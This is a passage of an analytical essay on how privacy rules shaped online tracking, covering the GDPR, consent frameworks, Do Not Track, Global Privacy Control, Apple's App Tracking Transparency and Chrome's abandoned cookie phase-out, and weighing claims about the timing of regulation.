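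The cookie rule is clearly entrenched, as the Commission has been trying to replace it since 2017. But it lends little support to Claim 2, which is specifically about early rules, and suggests that late rules can last just as long. It persists partly because advertisers would rather keep banners than let browsers refuse cookies for everyone, while privacy groups would rather keep banners than give up the consent requirement.

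Weak enforcement explains the worst banners. Regulators could have acted against most of the sites that Nouwens and colleagues examined, and the penalties they did impose worked. *Cookiescanner* (2023) mentions a €150 million fine against Google for making cookies harder to refuse than to accept. Google added a "reject all" button in 2022. This supports the part of Claim 4 about enforcement.

Perfect enforcement would still have left an honest banner on every site, though, and most of the burden that Farronato and colleagues measured comes from having to answer repeatedly. That fault lies in the rule's content. The EU required millions of websites to ask for consent but placed no such duty on the few companies that make browsers. RFC 2109 had addressed the browser makers but had no legal force, whereas the EU could have compelled them.

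It is harder to say whether the date caused that fault. Parliament imposed a protective default on an established industry in 2009, which counts against the objection to Claim 4, but the industry then tracked people for ten years under looser readings of the law. The Council's retreat in 2026 fits Claim 1 better, because the governments gave up a repair after companies warned that they would lose income. If Parliament restores Article 88b next year and the Council accepts it, that will be evidence that even a repair this late is possible.

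## The GDPR, a broad law for an established industry

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is much broader than the cookie rule, which covers what companies store on people's devices or read from them. It applies to almost anything an organisation does with personal data, from a hospital's patient records to an ad tech company's database. The EU adopted it in April 2016 and applied it from 25 May 2018. By then advertising networks had been tracking people for more than twenty years, and Google and Facebook were receiving more than half of the world's spending on digital advertising. The GDPR is therefore the best available test of what a strict law can do to an established industry.

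### What the GDPR requires

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to a person who can be identified, including online identifiers. American advertising networks had insisted in the 1990s that profiles kept under a cookie number were anonymous. Under the GDPR, everything an ad tech company records under the cookie number 7f3a91 is personal data, even if nobody there knows the woman's name. The law binds companies in the EU and companies elsewhere that sell to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour, so a Canadian shop that offers delivery to France has to comply.

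An organisation needs one of six legal grounds to use personal data. *Economic research on privacy regulation* (Johnson, 2023) explains that three of them matter to most companies. The shoe shop can use the woman's address to deliver her shoes because it has a contract with her. For some other uses it can claim a "legitimate interest", if it documents why that interest does not override her privacy. Otherwise it needs her consent, which EU regulators consider the most appropriate ground for websites and ad tech.

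Consent requires a clear action from the user, as the Planet49 ruling confirmed. A company that relies on consent has to explain each purpose in plain language, name every other company that will receive the data, and keep a record of each person's answer. It has to make withdrawing consent as easy as giving it, and it should not refuse a service to people who decline data uses the service does not need. Whatever its legal ground for using data, a company may collect only the data it needs, and people can ask to see, correct or delete what it holds.

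The GDPR's biggest change was to penalties. Before 2018, the maximum fine for a privacy violation ranged from €12,000 to €600,000 depending on the country, according to *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022). The GDPR raised the maximum to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

### Enforcement through the home regulator

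Each country's data protection authority enforces the GDPR. When a company operates in several countries, the authority in the country of its main European office takes the lead. This "one-stop shop" spares companies from answering to about thirty regulators, but it also lets them pick their regulator by choosing where to put that office. Google and Meta, which owns Facebook, both have their European headquarters in Ireland. If the woman complains to the French authority about Google, that authority can take part in the case, but the Irish authority normally leads it.

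Many authorities would have struggled to move quickly anyway. In 2020, 21 of 30 reported that they lacked enough staff, money and technical resources. Authorities published several reports criticising ad tech, but Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, found no fine that set a precedent for the industry until December 2020, two and a half years after the GDPR took effect. That month the French authority fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million over cookies. It enforced national privacy law, so it could bypass the one-stop shop and did not have to wait for the companies' home regulators.

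A public list showed 1,279 GDPR fines by September 2022, totalling about €2 billion. Most were for €10,000 or less, and the seven largest all went to Amazon, Meta and Google. Meta received a record €1.2 billion fine in May 2023, but for processing Europeans' data in the United States, not for behavioural advertising as such.

For many websites, breaking the rules remained cheaper than following them. Research cited by Johnson suggests that an advertisement sells for about twice as much when the buyer can recognise the user across sites. Suppose a news site earns €10 million a year from such advertisements. If half its readers refuse tracking and the advertisements shown to them sell at half price, the site loses €2.5 million a year. In July 2021 the French authority fined the newspaper site lefigaro.fr €50,000.

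### Fewer trackers, for a while

Researchers could measure the GDPR's effect on websites better than its effect on most businesses, because anyone can observe which outside companies a page contacts. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg visited more than 27,000 popular websites repeatedly during 2018, using a connection that made them look like a user in France. They recorded each site's technology vendors, the outside companies that supply such things as advertising, videos and visitor statistics. (Garrett Johnson also led the study of children's videos on YouTube.)

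| Change from before the GDPR | Soon after 25 May 2018 | End of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Use of all vendors | −15% | Back to the earlier level |
| Concentration among all vendors | +17% | Back to the earlier level |
| Use of advertising vendors | −24% | −6% |
| Concentration among advertising vendors | +25.3% | +6.3% |

Websites dropped small vendors more readily than large ones, and Google and Facebook accounted for the increase in market concentration. Concentration rose whether or not a site asked its visitors for consent, so the preference for large vendors seems to have come from the websites. They may have thought a well-known company offered a better product or less legal risk.

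Websites with a small share of European visitors cut more vendors than websites with a large share. Johnson and colleagues suggest this is because fines depend on worldwide revenue, so an American site with a few European readers risked a large fine to protect the small income they brought in.

The researchers are more confident in attributing the drop to the GDPR than in explaining the rebound. Three-quarters of the drop came within two days of the deadline, so other causes probably explain little of it. The rebound could reflect the lack of fines, but websites had been adding vendors for more than a decade and might have continued under any law.

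Peukert and colleagues followed 110,706 websites from May 2017 to November 2018. Among EU sites with EU audiences, the number of outside domains that a page contacted fell by 7.6% right after the GDPR took effect, and the number that set cookies fell by 10.4%. The number of domains contacted soon resumed its earlier growth. Third-party cookie use stayed lower for the remaining six months of the data, although new blocking in Safari and Firefox may explain a further drop that autumn.

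Peukert and colleagues found that concentration rose by only about 1.7%, measured as the sum of companies' squared market shares, which gives large companies more weight. Their estimate is probably much lower than the 17% found by Johnson and colleagues because they included many obscure sites around the world and used data collected from the United States, where websites had less reason to change what visitors saw. Both teams found that Google gained. It lost some websites as customers, but its rivals lost relatively more, and its share rose by about 0.3 percentage points from just under 30%. Without Google in the calculation, the increase in concentration disappeared.

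A newer study covers a longer period. In *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking*, Miller, Lukic and Skiera (2024) compared tracking on 294 websites of EU and non-EU publishers from May 2017 to December 2019. The average number of trackers rose from 16.6 before the GDPR to 22.8 afterwards on the EU sites, and from 9.3 to 19.4 on the others. The EU sites therefore added about four fewer trackers than the others, which left them 14.8% below the level the researchers expected.

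That percentage depends on the assumption that without the GDPR both groups would have added the same number of trackers. If the number on EU sites had instead grown at the same rate as on the others, it would have reached about 35, and the reduction would be 34%. But when Miller and colleagues accounted for the location of users as well as publishers, the reduction was only 1.7 trackers. The law reduced trackers that collect and share personal data but had a limited effect on advertising trackers. That limited effect is hard to reconcile with the lasting drop that Johnson and colleagues found among advertising vendors.

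*Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026), a review of research on web tracking, reports that companies also matched their identifiers with one another less often after the GDPR. It concludes that the overall structure of the tracking industry remained largely unaffected, and the evidence supports this. The GDPR probably slowed the growth of tracking in Europe. Websites at first dropped many of their vendors, which shows that they could do without them at short notice, but most websites soon had as many as before.

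### Apps and people who opt out

Janssen and colleagues studied apps in Google's Play Store before and after the GDPR and surveyed German app developers. In Johnson's summary, more apps left the store and fewer new ones entered it. Both changes were larger than those another team found in the British industries that the privacy regulator watched most closely, where 12% fewer businesses entered the market and 13% more left it. Janssen and colleagues then used a model of demand for apps to argue that consumers lost out because developers created fewer new apps.

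The loss of apps is plausible, but a before-and-after comparison can't separate the GDPR's effect from that of other changes in the store around the same time. A demand model also estimates an app's value from people's choices, so it can miss harm from data collection they never noticed.

Aridor and colleagues studied people who opted out of data collection, using data from a company that tracks searches on many travel websites and predicts who is likely to buy. They compared EU sites with non-EU travel sites in the northern hemisphere, which have similar holiday seasons. After the GDPR took effect, the company received less data from the EU sites because some people refused consent, and its revenue fell.

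The people who remained had longer search histories, perhaps partly because those who opted out had previously protected themselves by clearing their cookies. A woman who cleared her cookies after each of five searches would have looked to the company like five people who each searched once. When she opted out, those five misleading records disappeared, which may have made the remaining customers easier to predict. Opting out can therefore make the company's tracking of other people more accurate.

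Refusals to be tracked also make the GDPR's effects harder to measure. Goldberg and colleagues found that page views and online sales recorded by Adobe's measurement software fell by about 12% after the law took effect. Part of that drop was real, and part came from people who still visited and bought but no longer let Adobe count them. The researchers could conclude only that the real drop was at least about 0.5%.

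### Control groups and consumer benefits

Economists studying the GDPR have few comparison groups like the general-audience channels available to the study of children's videos on YouTube. The law took effect in every EU country on the same day, so no member state can serve as a comparison for another. It also covers many foreign companies and influenced others that it did not cover. Peukert and colleagues found that non-EU websites with non-EU audiences, which had no legal duty to comply, contacted 2.2% fewer third-party domains. If the comparison group also responds to the law in this way, the study will underestimate the law's effect.

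The other large problem is knowing whether companies complied. If a study finds that the GDPR did little, the rules may have been weak or companies may have ignored them. Johnson warns other economists not to assume that companies do what the GDPR requires.

Most research on how the GDPR affected businesses has found that it harmed them. The number of venture capital deals for EU technology companies fell by 26% compared with the United States and other countries, and profit margins fell by 1.9% in data-intensive industries. But some expected harms were small or absent. News and media sites kept producing as much new content as before, and one large publisher lost only a modest amount of advertising revenue, mainly because most of its visitors consented.

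Consumer benefits are harder to measure because privacy has no observable market price. Polish university students surveyed before the GDPR took effect valued four of the rights it would give them at €6.50 a month. But annual surveys of Norwegian students from 2018 to 2020 showed no increase in their sense of control over their data. There is more objective evidence from Microsoft's cloud service, where by the GDPR's second year EU companies were storing 26% less data than if they had followed the American trend. That leaves less data to steal or misuse, but no study has estimated the monetary value of this benefit to compare it with the lost investment. So although this research documents many costs, it doesn't show that they exceeded the benefits.

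### The Transparency and Consent Framework

The Transparency and Consent Framework (TCF) is the advertising industry's common framework for passing on the answers people give to consent banners. IAB Europe runs this voluntary standard, which the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) describes as particularly relevant to the automated auctions that sell advertising space.

When the woman answers the banner on a news site, the site's consent software records her choices in a short code called a TC String. The site passes the code to the companies in the framework so they can see what she agreed to. The TCF added a record of permission to the auction without changing how the auction works.

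With no fines to guide them, companies decided for themselves what counted as compliance. Many sites, for example, loaded cookies before visitors had responded to the consent banner.

Complaints against the TCF began in 2019. In February 2022 the Belgian data protection authority, which led the case because IAB Europe is in Brussels, fined the trade body €250,000 and ordered it to submit a plan to correct the framework. IAB Europe replied that it only offered a standard and could not identify anyone from a TC String. The Belgian court hearing the appeal sent the main legal questions to the EU Court of Justice.

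In March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that a TC String is personal data when someone can link it to a person, for example through her device's IP address. It also held that IAB Europe can be a joint controller, which means it shares legal responsibility with the companies that use the framework, because it influences how they record people's choices. DataGuidance reported that this responsibility does not automatically extend to what the companies do with the data afterwards.

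The Brussels court applied this ruling on 14 May 2025. It upheld the fine and found that IAB Europe had no legal ground for processing TC Strings and had failed to tell people about the processing. But it rejected the regulator's view that IAB Europe was also responsible for the auctions. Accounts differ on how much of the regulator's original decision survived. The Belgian Data Protection Authority's *The Market Court rules in the IAB Europe case* (2025) says the court annulled the decision on procedural grounds while endorsing its reasoning. Debusseré and Roex, the complainants' lawyers, say the court annulled only three points, two of which were procedural defects that the court itself corrected.

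Neither court decided whether the auctions are lawful, because the complainants had limited their case to the TCF. The judgment also concerns an older version of the framework. In January 2026 the Brussels court annulled the regulator's approval of the correction plan because the plan went beyond IAB Europe's responsibility. The regulator now has to decide again (IAB Europe, 2026). More than six years after the first complaints, the industry still had no approved plan for correcting its main method of obtaining consent.

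### Pay or consent at Meta

Until November 2023, five and a half years after the GDPR took effect, Meta did not ask its European users for consent to behavioural advertising in the form the courts required. The pressure to do so came largely from outside the GDPR's one-stop shop. In 2019 Germany's competition authority had prohibited Meta from combining data from different sources without users' consent. Meta challenged the order, and in July 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled against the company. A new EU law, the Digital Markets Act, was also about to restrict how the largest platforms combine personal data.

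Meta responded with a choice that critics call "pay or consent". Users of Facebook and Instagram could accept full tracking for advertising or pay a monthly subscription for a version without advertisements. Meta told Fortune (2024) that this followed the direction of Europe's highest court and complied with the DMA. A company can reasonably charge people who won't share their data, but Meta did not offer a free version with advertisements and less tracking.

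The DMA uses the GDPR's definition of consent but adds that a gatekeeper must offer a less personalised but equivalent service to people who refuse consent. The European Commission enforces the DMA directly and can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, or 20% for repeat offences. On 23 April 2025 it fined Meta €200 million. Euronews (2026) put Meta's 2024 revenue at about €150 billion, so the fine was roughly 0.13% of that. The fine covered only March to November 2024, because Meta had since added a free option with "less personalised" advertisements, which users could reach only after first choosing to see advertisements.

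In June 2025 the European Commission warned Meta that it might impose daily fines. Six months later the Commission acknowledged Meta's promise to give users an effective choice between full personalisation and sharing less data, starting in January 2026 (European Commission, 2025).

The consumer organisation BEUC thinks the new version still breaks the law. BEUC's *Users Still Stuck in the Mud* (March 2026) credits Meta with removing a misleading screen that told people they were "all set" before they reached the choice about tracking. But that choice still comes second, full personalisation is probably preselected, and people who choose less tracking get advertising breaks that interrupt their browsing. BEUC argues that having less data does not oblige Meta to add interruptions. That is technically convincing, although Meta may need to show more advertisements if each one earns less. BEUC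 has asked the Commission to impose the daily fines.

Even on BEUC's account, Meta's users now have an option they lacked in 2023. The DMA achieved this within two years of binding the company, although it came six years after the GDPR and relied on that law's standard of consent. Stronger enforcement, the DMA's more specific duty and the 2023 court ruling probably explain why it worked faster. The laws' dates cannot, since the later law was the faster one. This supports Claim 4, that defaults and enforcement matter more than dates.

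### Which costs came from acting late

Any broad privacy law would have brought some of the GDPR's costs, whenever it was passed. Companies have to keep records, answer requests and hire people who understand the rules, which is harder for small firms. Companies also lose data when people are free to refuse. If Europe had passed the same law in 1996, the advertising networks would have faced these costs from the start.

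Other problems seem to have come more from regulating late. In 2018 companies had to rebuild databases and contracts that they had designed without the GDPR in mind, and publishers already depended on income from tracking. Websites that wanted a safe vendor could turn to Google, which did not exist in 1996. The industry also had a trade body that could write a common standard and defend it in court for years.

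None of the studies can separate these two kinds of cost directly. They compare Europe before and after a single date, or Europe with other places, and nobody can observe what the GDPR would have done to a young industry. But some of their results give indirect evidence.

New companies had no old systems to rebuild, so the fall in new apps and in venture capital deals, which hit early-stage companies hardest, seems to come mainly from the law itself rather than from its late arrival. Apps that left the store are harder to classify, because their developers may have found either converting existing systems or continuing to comply too expensive. Even for new companies, the two causes can't be fully separated, because these companies had to compete with large ones that had grown up without such a law.

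The rise in concentration probably has both causes. Peukert and colleagues found that it depended entirely on Google, which already dominated the market. But Johnson reports that a French deadline for websites to comply, around April 2021, again brought a fall in vendors and a rise in concentration. Limiting data exchange between companies seems to favour large vendors each time regulators do it, so an earlier law might have favoured DoubleClick.

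That second drop also helps to explain the rebound of 2018. If websites had depended on their vendors too heavily for any law to change their behavior, the French deadline should have had little effect. Tracking was expensive to give up, which supports the claim that practices left unregulated become too costly to change (Claim 1), but it persisted under the GDPR in large part because the risk of punishment was low.

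Waiting did give legislators more information, as Claim 3 predicts. Economists and officials had warned since at least 2011 that privacy rules could favour large companies, but the GDPR, which the EU adopted five years later, favoured them anyway.

Europe had also tried to regulate early, with a general data protection directive in October 1995 that predated the behavioural advertising industry. The industry grew up in Europe under that directive, but the directive applied to companies outside Europe only if they used equipment there, its fines were small, and authorities enforced some privacy laws so rarely that, in Johnson's account, ignoring them was a viable strategy.

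## Tracking settings in browsers and phones

Under the EU cookie rule and the GDPR, millions of websites each ask people about tracking, although people could answer once through a setting in their browser or phone. European data protection authorities have asked browser makers since 1999 to block third-party cookies by default, according to Zuiderveen Borgesius. The authorities had little power to require this, because data protection law binds whoever decides how to use the data, which is rarely the browser maker. Privacy settings came instead from voluntary standards, decisions by Apple and Google, and eventually a California law.

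### P3P and its false policies

In 2002 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P). It resembled the certified cookies that Dan Jaye had proposed in 1997, but without the certificates. A website described its data practices in a code that browsers could read. The browser compared the code with the user's preferences and could block the site's cookies if the two did not match.

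Websites and browser makers each had little reason to adopt P3P until the other did. Internet Explorer was the only major browser to adopt it, and most of its users never knew it had. *The Promise and Shortcomings of Privacy Multistakeholder Policymaking* (Tene and Hughes, 2014) reports that thousands of websites, including some of the most popular, posted false P3P codes that got their cookies past the browser's filter.

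### Do Not Track

In December 2010 the FTC concluded that the industry's efforts to regulate itself had been "too slow" and proposed a simpler setting called Do Not Track. The FTC did not plan to build the setting and could not order anyone else to build it. David Vladeck, an FTC official, said a mandatory system would need an act of Congress, according to *Agency Proposes 'Do Not Track' Option for Web Users* by the blogger Dissent (2010).

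Browser makers added the setting anyway. Firefox, Internet Explorer and Safari had it by April 2011, and Chrome followed in November 2012. If the woman who looked at running shoes turned the setting on, her browser added the line "DNT: 1" to each request. The advertising company on the news site's page still received her identifier, 7f3a91, along with the signal not to track her, so the signal worked only if the company chose to act on it.

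In September 2011 the W3C set up a working group to decide how browsers should send the Do Not Track signal and what companies should do when they received it. Engineers could settle the first question, but the second depended on what "tracking" meant, and the group argued about that for more than two years.

The FTC and European regulators wanted Do Not Track to stop companies from collecting data, so the advertising company would not record the woman's visit to the news site. Surveys cited by Zuiderveen Borgesius found that most people expected this too. Many advertising firms preferred to keep recording her visits but stop using them to choose her advertisements. The Digital Advertising Alliance, a coalition of trade bodies, offered even less in its 2013 proposal. Companies would have deleted the addresses of the pages people visited but kept the interests they had inferred from them,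 such as "interested in travel", according to Perkins Coie's *An Uncertain Future for Do Not Track* (2013). The woman could have turned on Do Not Track and still seen advertisements for running shoes because a company had labelled her a runner.

The group rejected that proposal in July 2013, and the alliance left in September. Inside Privacy's *Digital Advertising Alliance Leaves Do Not Track Group* noted that the group still had no definition of tracking two years after its first meeting.

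Members also disagreed about technical facts. Shane Wiley of Yahoo argued that companies could make data anonymous by scrambling the identifiers. Edward Felten of Princeton and Jonathan Mayer of Stanford replied that the data remained personal if someone could link it to a person again. Their objection was reasonable, because if 7f3a91 always becomes the same scrambled code, a company can still combine the woman's visits into one profile.

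Tene and Hughes interviewed people from the industry, government and privacy groups. By their count, the group had received more than 9,000 comments and listed 242 issues. Its chairs had no authority to force a decision. Privacy advocates attended unpaid, while companies sent salaried lawyers and lobbyists. Because no law required companies to reach an agreement, they could keep tracking people during the talks and lost nothing by stalling. Not all of them wanted to stall, and some industry participants worried less about privacy advocates than about rivals using the standard to gain an advantage.

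### Microsoft turns the signal on

On 31 May 2012 Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send the Do Not Track signal by default. The company wanted customers to have a browser that was "private by default", according to eWeek's *Microsoft Sets Do Not Track as Default in Internet Explorer 10*. The Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade body, called the decision "a step backwards in consumer choice" in *“Do Not Track” Set to “On” By Default in Internet Explorer 10* (2012).

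Roy Fielding, an editor of the Do Not Track standard, wrote a patch that told Apache, the software behind about 60% of websites, to ignore the signal from Microsoft's new browser (The Register, *Apache man disables Internet Explorer 10 privacy setting*, 2012). IAPP's *Web Software to Ignore DNT by Default Setting* (2012) quotes his explanation that the signal protects nobody unless the companies receiving it believe "it was set by a real human being". The Digital Advertising Alliance told its members they could ignore Microsoft's signal, and Yahoo said it would.

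Fielding was right that a default is weak evidence of what a particular user wants, but so is the absence of a signal from a browser. Zuiderveen Borgesius saw some irony in advertisers insisting on a deliberate choice when they were already tracking hundreds of millions of people who had never made one.

Tene and Hughes found that advertisers had been willing to negotiate because they expected most users to leave the signal off. DoubleClick had made a similar prediction about cookie settings in 1997. Everyone they interviewed described Microsoft's decision as a disaster for the talks. One participant thought Microsoft had done it to gain an advantage over Google, which sold more advertising than Microsoft and so had more to lose.

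Yahoo stopped honouring the Do Not Track signal in 2014, and Microsoft stopped sending it by default in 2015. W3C closed the group developing the standard in January 2019 because too few companies had adopted it. The final text, W3C's *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (2019), defined tracking roughly as collecting data on someone's activity across unrelated sites and using it elsewhere, but it did not require companies that received the signal to do anything. Apple removed the setting from Safari in February 2019. University of Oxford's *Do Not Track* (2020) explains that by then the setting could make users easier to track, because an unusual combination of browser settings helps companies recognise a device.

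Companies could ignore the Do Not Track signal because no law required them to obey it. From 2014 California required websites to disclose how they responded to the signal, but a site could comply by disclosing that it did nothing. Zuiderveen Borgesius suggested that a company that answered the signal with "OK, I won't track you" might be bound by contract, but a cautious company would avoid that risk by not answering.

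### Global Privacy Control

In 2020 a group of browser makers, publishers and privacy advocates launched Global Privacy Control (GPC), a signal that works almost exactly like Do Not Track. The main difference is that California law makes it binding. The state's privacy law lets people opt out of the sale or "sharing" of their data. It defines sharing as passing data to other companies for behavioural advertising. A site that receives GPC from a Californian must treat it as a valid opt-out.

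The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2026) gives examples of how businesses must respond to Global Privacy Control (GPC), an opt-out signal sent by a browser. Suppose a woman in California visits a shoe shop's website with GPC on. The shop must stop passing on data linked to her browser. If she is logged in, the opt-out also covers her account and any data about her that the shop sells offline. The shop may tell her that the signal conflicts with her account settings and ask for consent, but it must obey the signal unless she agrees. If she later logs in from a phone that does not send GPC, the shop cannot treat the missing signal as permission.

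California avoided the argument that had paralysed the W3C group by regulating the sale and sharing of data without trying to define tracking. The law is narrower than what the FTC wanted in 2010, because the shop can still record what the woman does in its own store.

The state has fined companies that ignored the signal. In 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle with the attorney general over violations that included failing to honour GPC. In November 2026 the vehicle maker Polaris settled with the state's privacy agency, CalPrivacy, for $910,986. *CalPrivacy's Polaris Enforcement* (De La Torre, 2026) reports that the company had ignored browser signals and that its "Decline All" button triggered a Meta tracking tool. The same month, FedEx agreed to pay nearly $3 million over claims that it shared visitors' data with advertisers without telling them or letting them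 opt out, according to Law360's *FedEx Hit With $3M Calif. Privacy Fine Over Ad Tracking*.

These are small sums for companies of this size, and many others apparently still take the risk. *Explaining GPC* (Rijo, 2026) reports a March 2026 audit of 7,634 websites in which Google ignored the signal in 86% of cases. Some of those cases may be lawful, since California does not ban every cookie that a company sets after receiving GPC. Even so, making the signal binding has not brought companies close to full compliance.

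The other weakness is that people need a browser that can send the signal. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill requiring this in 2024, partly because he did not want to impose a mandate on the makers of phone operating systems. In 2025 he signed a narrower bill that covers only browsers. Every browser must offer an opt-out signal on computers and phones by 1 January 2027, according to CalPrivacy's *California’s Opt Me Out Act* (2026). Browser makers are not liable if a website ignores the signal, according to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 566*. The Markup's *Why a new California law could change the way all Americans browse* (2025) predicts that the law will help people across the country. Of the 23 states with comprehensive privacy laws, more than half require or recommend that companies honour such signals, according to Gilbert's *What to expect when you’re expecting the Global Privacy Control*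 (2026).

On 4 December 2026 CalPrivacy (2026) also proposed tightening its rules to name GPC and to require sites to obey a signal before they load tools that sell or share data. The public can comment until 20 January 2027.

However, the law does not require browser makers to turn the signal on. If DoubleClick was right about defaults, most Californians will never use the new setting. The law will still help people who already object to tracking and are willing to look for a way to refuse it, because using one setting is better than opting out at every site.

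### How Apple's prompt works

Apple's App Tracking Transparency (ATT), which took effect on 26 April 2021, does not depend on the advertiser's cooperation in the same way. Every iPhone has an advertising identifier, a long number that does for apps what a third-party cookie does for websites. Suppose the shoe shop and the news site both have apps that contain the same advertising company's code. Before ATT, each app could read the number and send it to the company, which could tell that the same woman used both. She could turn the identifier off, but only if she found the option in her phone's settings.

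Now the process has four steps:

1. The app asks the phone's operating system for permission to track.
2. The phone asks the user whether to let the app track her activity across other companies' apps and websites. Apple wrote the question, though the developer can add a short explanation.
3. She taps "Allow" or "Ask App Not to Track".
4. If she allows it, the operating system gives the app her number. If she refuses, it gives the app a row of zeros.

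The zeros are the same on every phone, so the advertising company cannot use them to connect the two apps. An app that never asks for permission also gets the zeros. In effect, Apple changed the default from opt-out to opt-in and made the phone enforce it.

Apple can enforce only part of the policy through the phone itself. It also forbids apps to recognise users by other means, such as an email address or a "fingerprint" built from the device's technical details. It cannot block these methods as easily as it can withhold the phone's advertising identifier, so it has to catch developers who break the rule and threaten to remove their apps from its store.

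### What happened after the prompt

Estimates of how many people allow tracking depend on whom researchers count. The analytics firm Flurry found that about a quarter of users worldwide allowed it a year after the launch. AppsFlyer, which measures advertising in apps, counted only people who had seen the prompt and got about 46%. By both measures, more people refused than agreed, while few had looked for the old setting.

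Tracking continued after the change. In *Goodbye Tracking?* (2022), Konrad Kollnig and colleagues at Oxford compared 1,759 iPhone apps before and after it. Apps could no longer get the identifier without permission, but they contained about as many tracking tools as before. The researchers also found nine apps using a fingerprint generated by a subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba, in breach of Apple's rules. Large companies that collect a lot of data in their own apps lost less than companies that depended on combining data from many apps.

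Even so, Meta estimated that the change would cost it about $10 billion in 2022. *Evaluating the Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms* (2024), by Guy Aridor and colleagues, found that the share of people who clicked on Meta advertisements aimed at likely buyers fell by about 37%. Online shops that had relied heavily on Meta lost more than a third of their revenue compared with shops that had relied on it less, and small firms suffered most.

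An experiment on Meta's platform supports the same conclusion. Nils Wernerfelt and colleagues, some of whom worked for Meta, chose who saw an advertisement without using data from outside websites and apps. They estimated that losing this data would raise the typical advertiser's cost of winning a new customer from about $44 to $60, and again the loss was larger for small advertisers. This is good evidence that the data is valuable to the firms that use it, but weaker evidence of its value to the economy as a whole, since other shops may gain the sales these firms lose.

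There is also some evidence that ATT benefited consumers, an effect that researchers have struggled to measure for GDPR. Bo Bian and colleagues found that complaints about financial fraud fell after ATT in places with many iPhone users. A 10% larger share of iPhone users was associated with about 3% fewer complaints. These places tend to be richer and may differ in other ways, but it is plausible that less data in circulation led to less fraud.

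Meta's revenue slipped from $118 billion in 2021 to $117 billion in 2022, then recovered to $135 billion in 2023 as the company improved its predictions from the data it still had, which many small shops could not do.

### The rulings on Apple's own advertising

Apple also sells advertisements, mostly in its App Store, and chooses them partly based on what people do in its own services. It does not count this as tracking because no other company's data is involved, so its apps do not show the ATT prompt.

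In March 2025 France's competition authority fined Apple €150 million for how it introduced ATT. The authority accepted the aim of protecting privacy but objected that Apple's prompt did not meet the GDPR's requirements for consent, so other companies' apps had to show their own consent screen as well. Users had to agree twice to be tracked but refuse only once. Apple at first did not ask users to consent to its own personalised advertising, and later asked only once. The system hurt small publishers most because they had little data of their own.

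Italy's authority fined Apple €98.6 million in December 2025, also over the double request. In February 2025, Germany's authority had reached the preliminary view that Apple defined tracking in a way that exempted its own business. Apple replied that it holds itself to a higher standard than other developers, since it lets users turn off personalised advertising in its apps. In October 2025, it warned that regulators might force it to withdraw ATT in Europe.

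The regulators had a good case, because Apple could withhold an identifier from other companies without asking a gentler question about its own advertisements. Answering their objections does not require removing the prompt. Apple could ask the same question about its own services, and other apps could ask once instead of twice if the prompt satisfied the GDPR.

### Chrome's cookie plan

In January 2020 Google promised to remove third-party cookies from Chrome within two years. Apple and Mozilla had already begun to block them, but Google said blocking them without a replacement would hurt publishers and push companies towards fingerprinting. Its planned replacement, a set of tools called the Privacy Sandbox, would let advertisers reach people by their interests while keeping most of the data in the browser.

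One tool, Topics, would have sorted a user's recent browsing into broad subjects and given an advertising company up to three of them. Third-party cookies, Ng notes in *Algorithmic Advertising as a Wicked Problem*, can record the exact pages a person visits. With Topics, the company on the news site might have learned that the woman was interested in running, but not which shoes she had looked at. A second tool would have let the shoe shop store a reminder of her visit in her browser, which would then have run part of the advertising auction.

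Rival advertising companies and publishers complained to the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which opened an investigation in January 2021. Without the cookies, these companies would have lost much of their data, while Google would have kept what it collected from searches, YouTube and people logged in to its services. Google would also have designed the tools that its rivals had to use instead. In February 2022 the CMA accepted binding commitments from Google not to favour its own business and not to remove the cookies until the CMA was satisfied. Google also had to wait at least 60 days before removing them, so that the CMA could make a final check.

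Google missed its original deadline and set three more. In late 2023, Digiday's *A History of Ad Tech Chapter 4* put Chrome's share of the browser market at 64% and still predicted that the cookies would be gone within a year. Google turned them off for 1% of Chrome users in January 2024 as a test. By Google's figures, publishers using its ad server lost about a third of their automated advertising revenue from these users without a replacement for the cookies, and about a fifth with the Privacy Sandbox.

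In July 2024 Google abandoned its plan to remove third-party cookies from Chrome and said it would let users choose instead. In April 2025 it also dropped the prompt that would have offered this choice. Users could still block the cookies in Chrome's settings, but Chrome allowed them by default. The CMA released Google from its commitments that October because the plan they covered no longer existed, and Google retired most of the Privacy Sandbox.

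The CMA slowed Google down, but it never told Google to keep the cookies. Its concern about competition was reasonable, since small vendors had lost ground to Google after the GDPR. It could have insisted that Google give up a comparable amount of its own data, which would have protected both rivals and users. That would have been a much larger intervention, and Google might have preferred to keep the cookies anyway.

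### Who controls the setting

Do Not Track and GPC are the closest this history comes to a controlled comparison. The two signals are nearly identical, most browsers have left both off by default, and the industry was well established when each appeared. Companies ignored Do Not Track without penalty, whereas some that ignored GPC have been penalized. This supports the part of Claim 4 about enforcement, though incomplete compliance with GPC suggests that a legal duty also needs frequent checks.

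ATT combined a protective default with a technical barrier, and it changed tracking more in a few months than Do Not Track had in eight years. This is strong evidence against the broad version of Claim 1, which says that unregulated practices become too costly to change. Apple changed the default 27 years after the invention of the cookie, when companies and small shops depended heavily on tracking, and the industry survived despite the large cost.

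Chrome's history supports a narrower version of the claim. In 1997 Netscape and Microsoft had customers who wanted advertising income. By 2020 Google made the most popular browser and was also the largest seller of online advertising, and its rivals depended so much on third-party cookies that a competition authority had to protect their access to them. If browsers had followed the 1997 standard and refused third-party cookies by default, the advertising companies would have built their businesses on something else, and Google could not have hurt them by taking the cookies away.

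Leaving the decision to such companies has other drawbacks. Apple could write a rule stricter for its competitors than for itself, and it can withdraw the rule when it likes. People with Android phones, which tend to be cheaper, got no equivalent prompt from Google, only an option to delete their advertising identifier. A law could require the same default on every phone and browser and apply it to the maker's own advertising. California has begun to regulate browser makers but lets them choose the default. In their draft, EU governments removed Article 88b, which would have made browser signals binding.

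## Frontier AI rules adopted from 2023 to 2026

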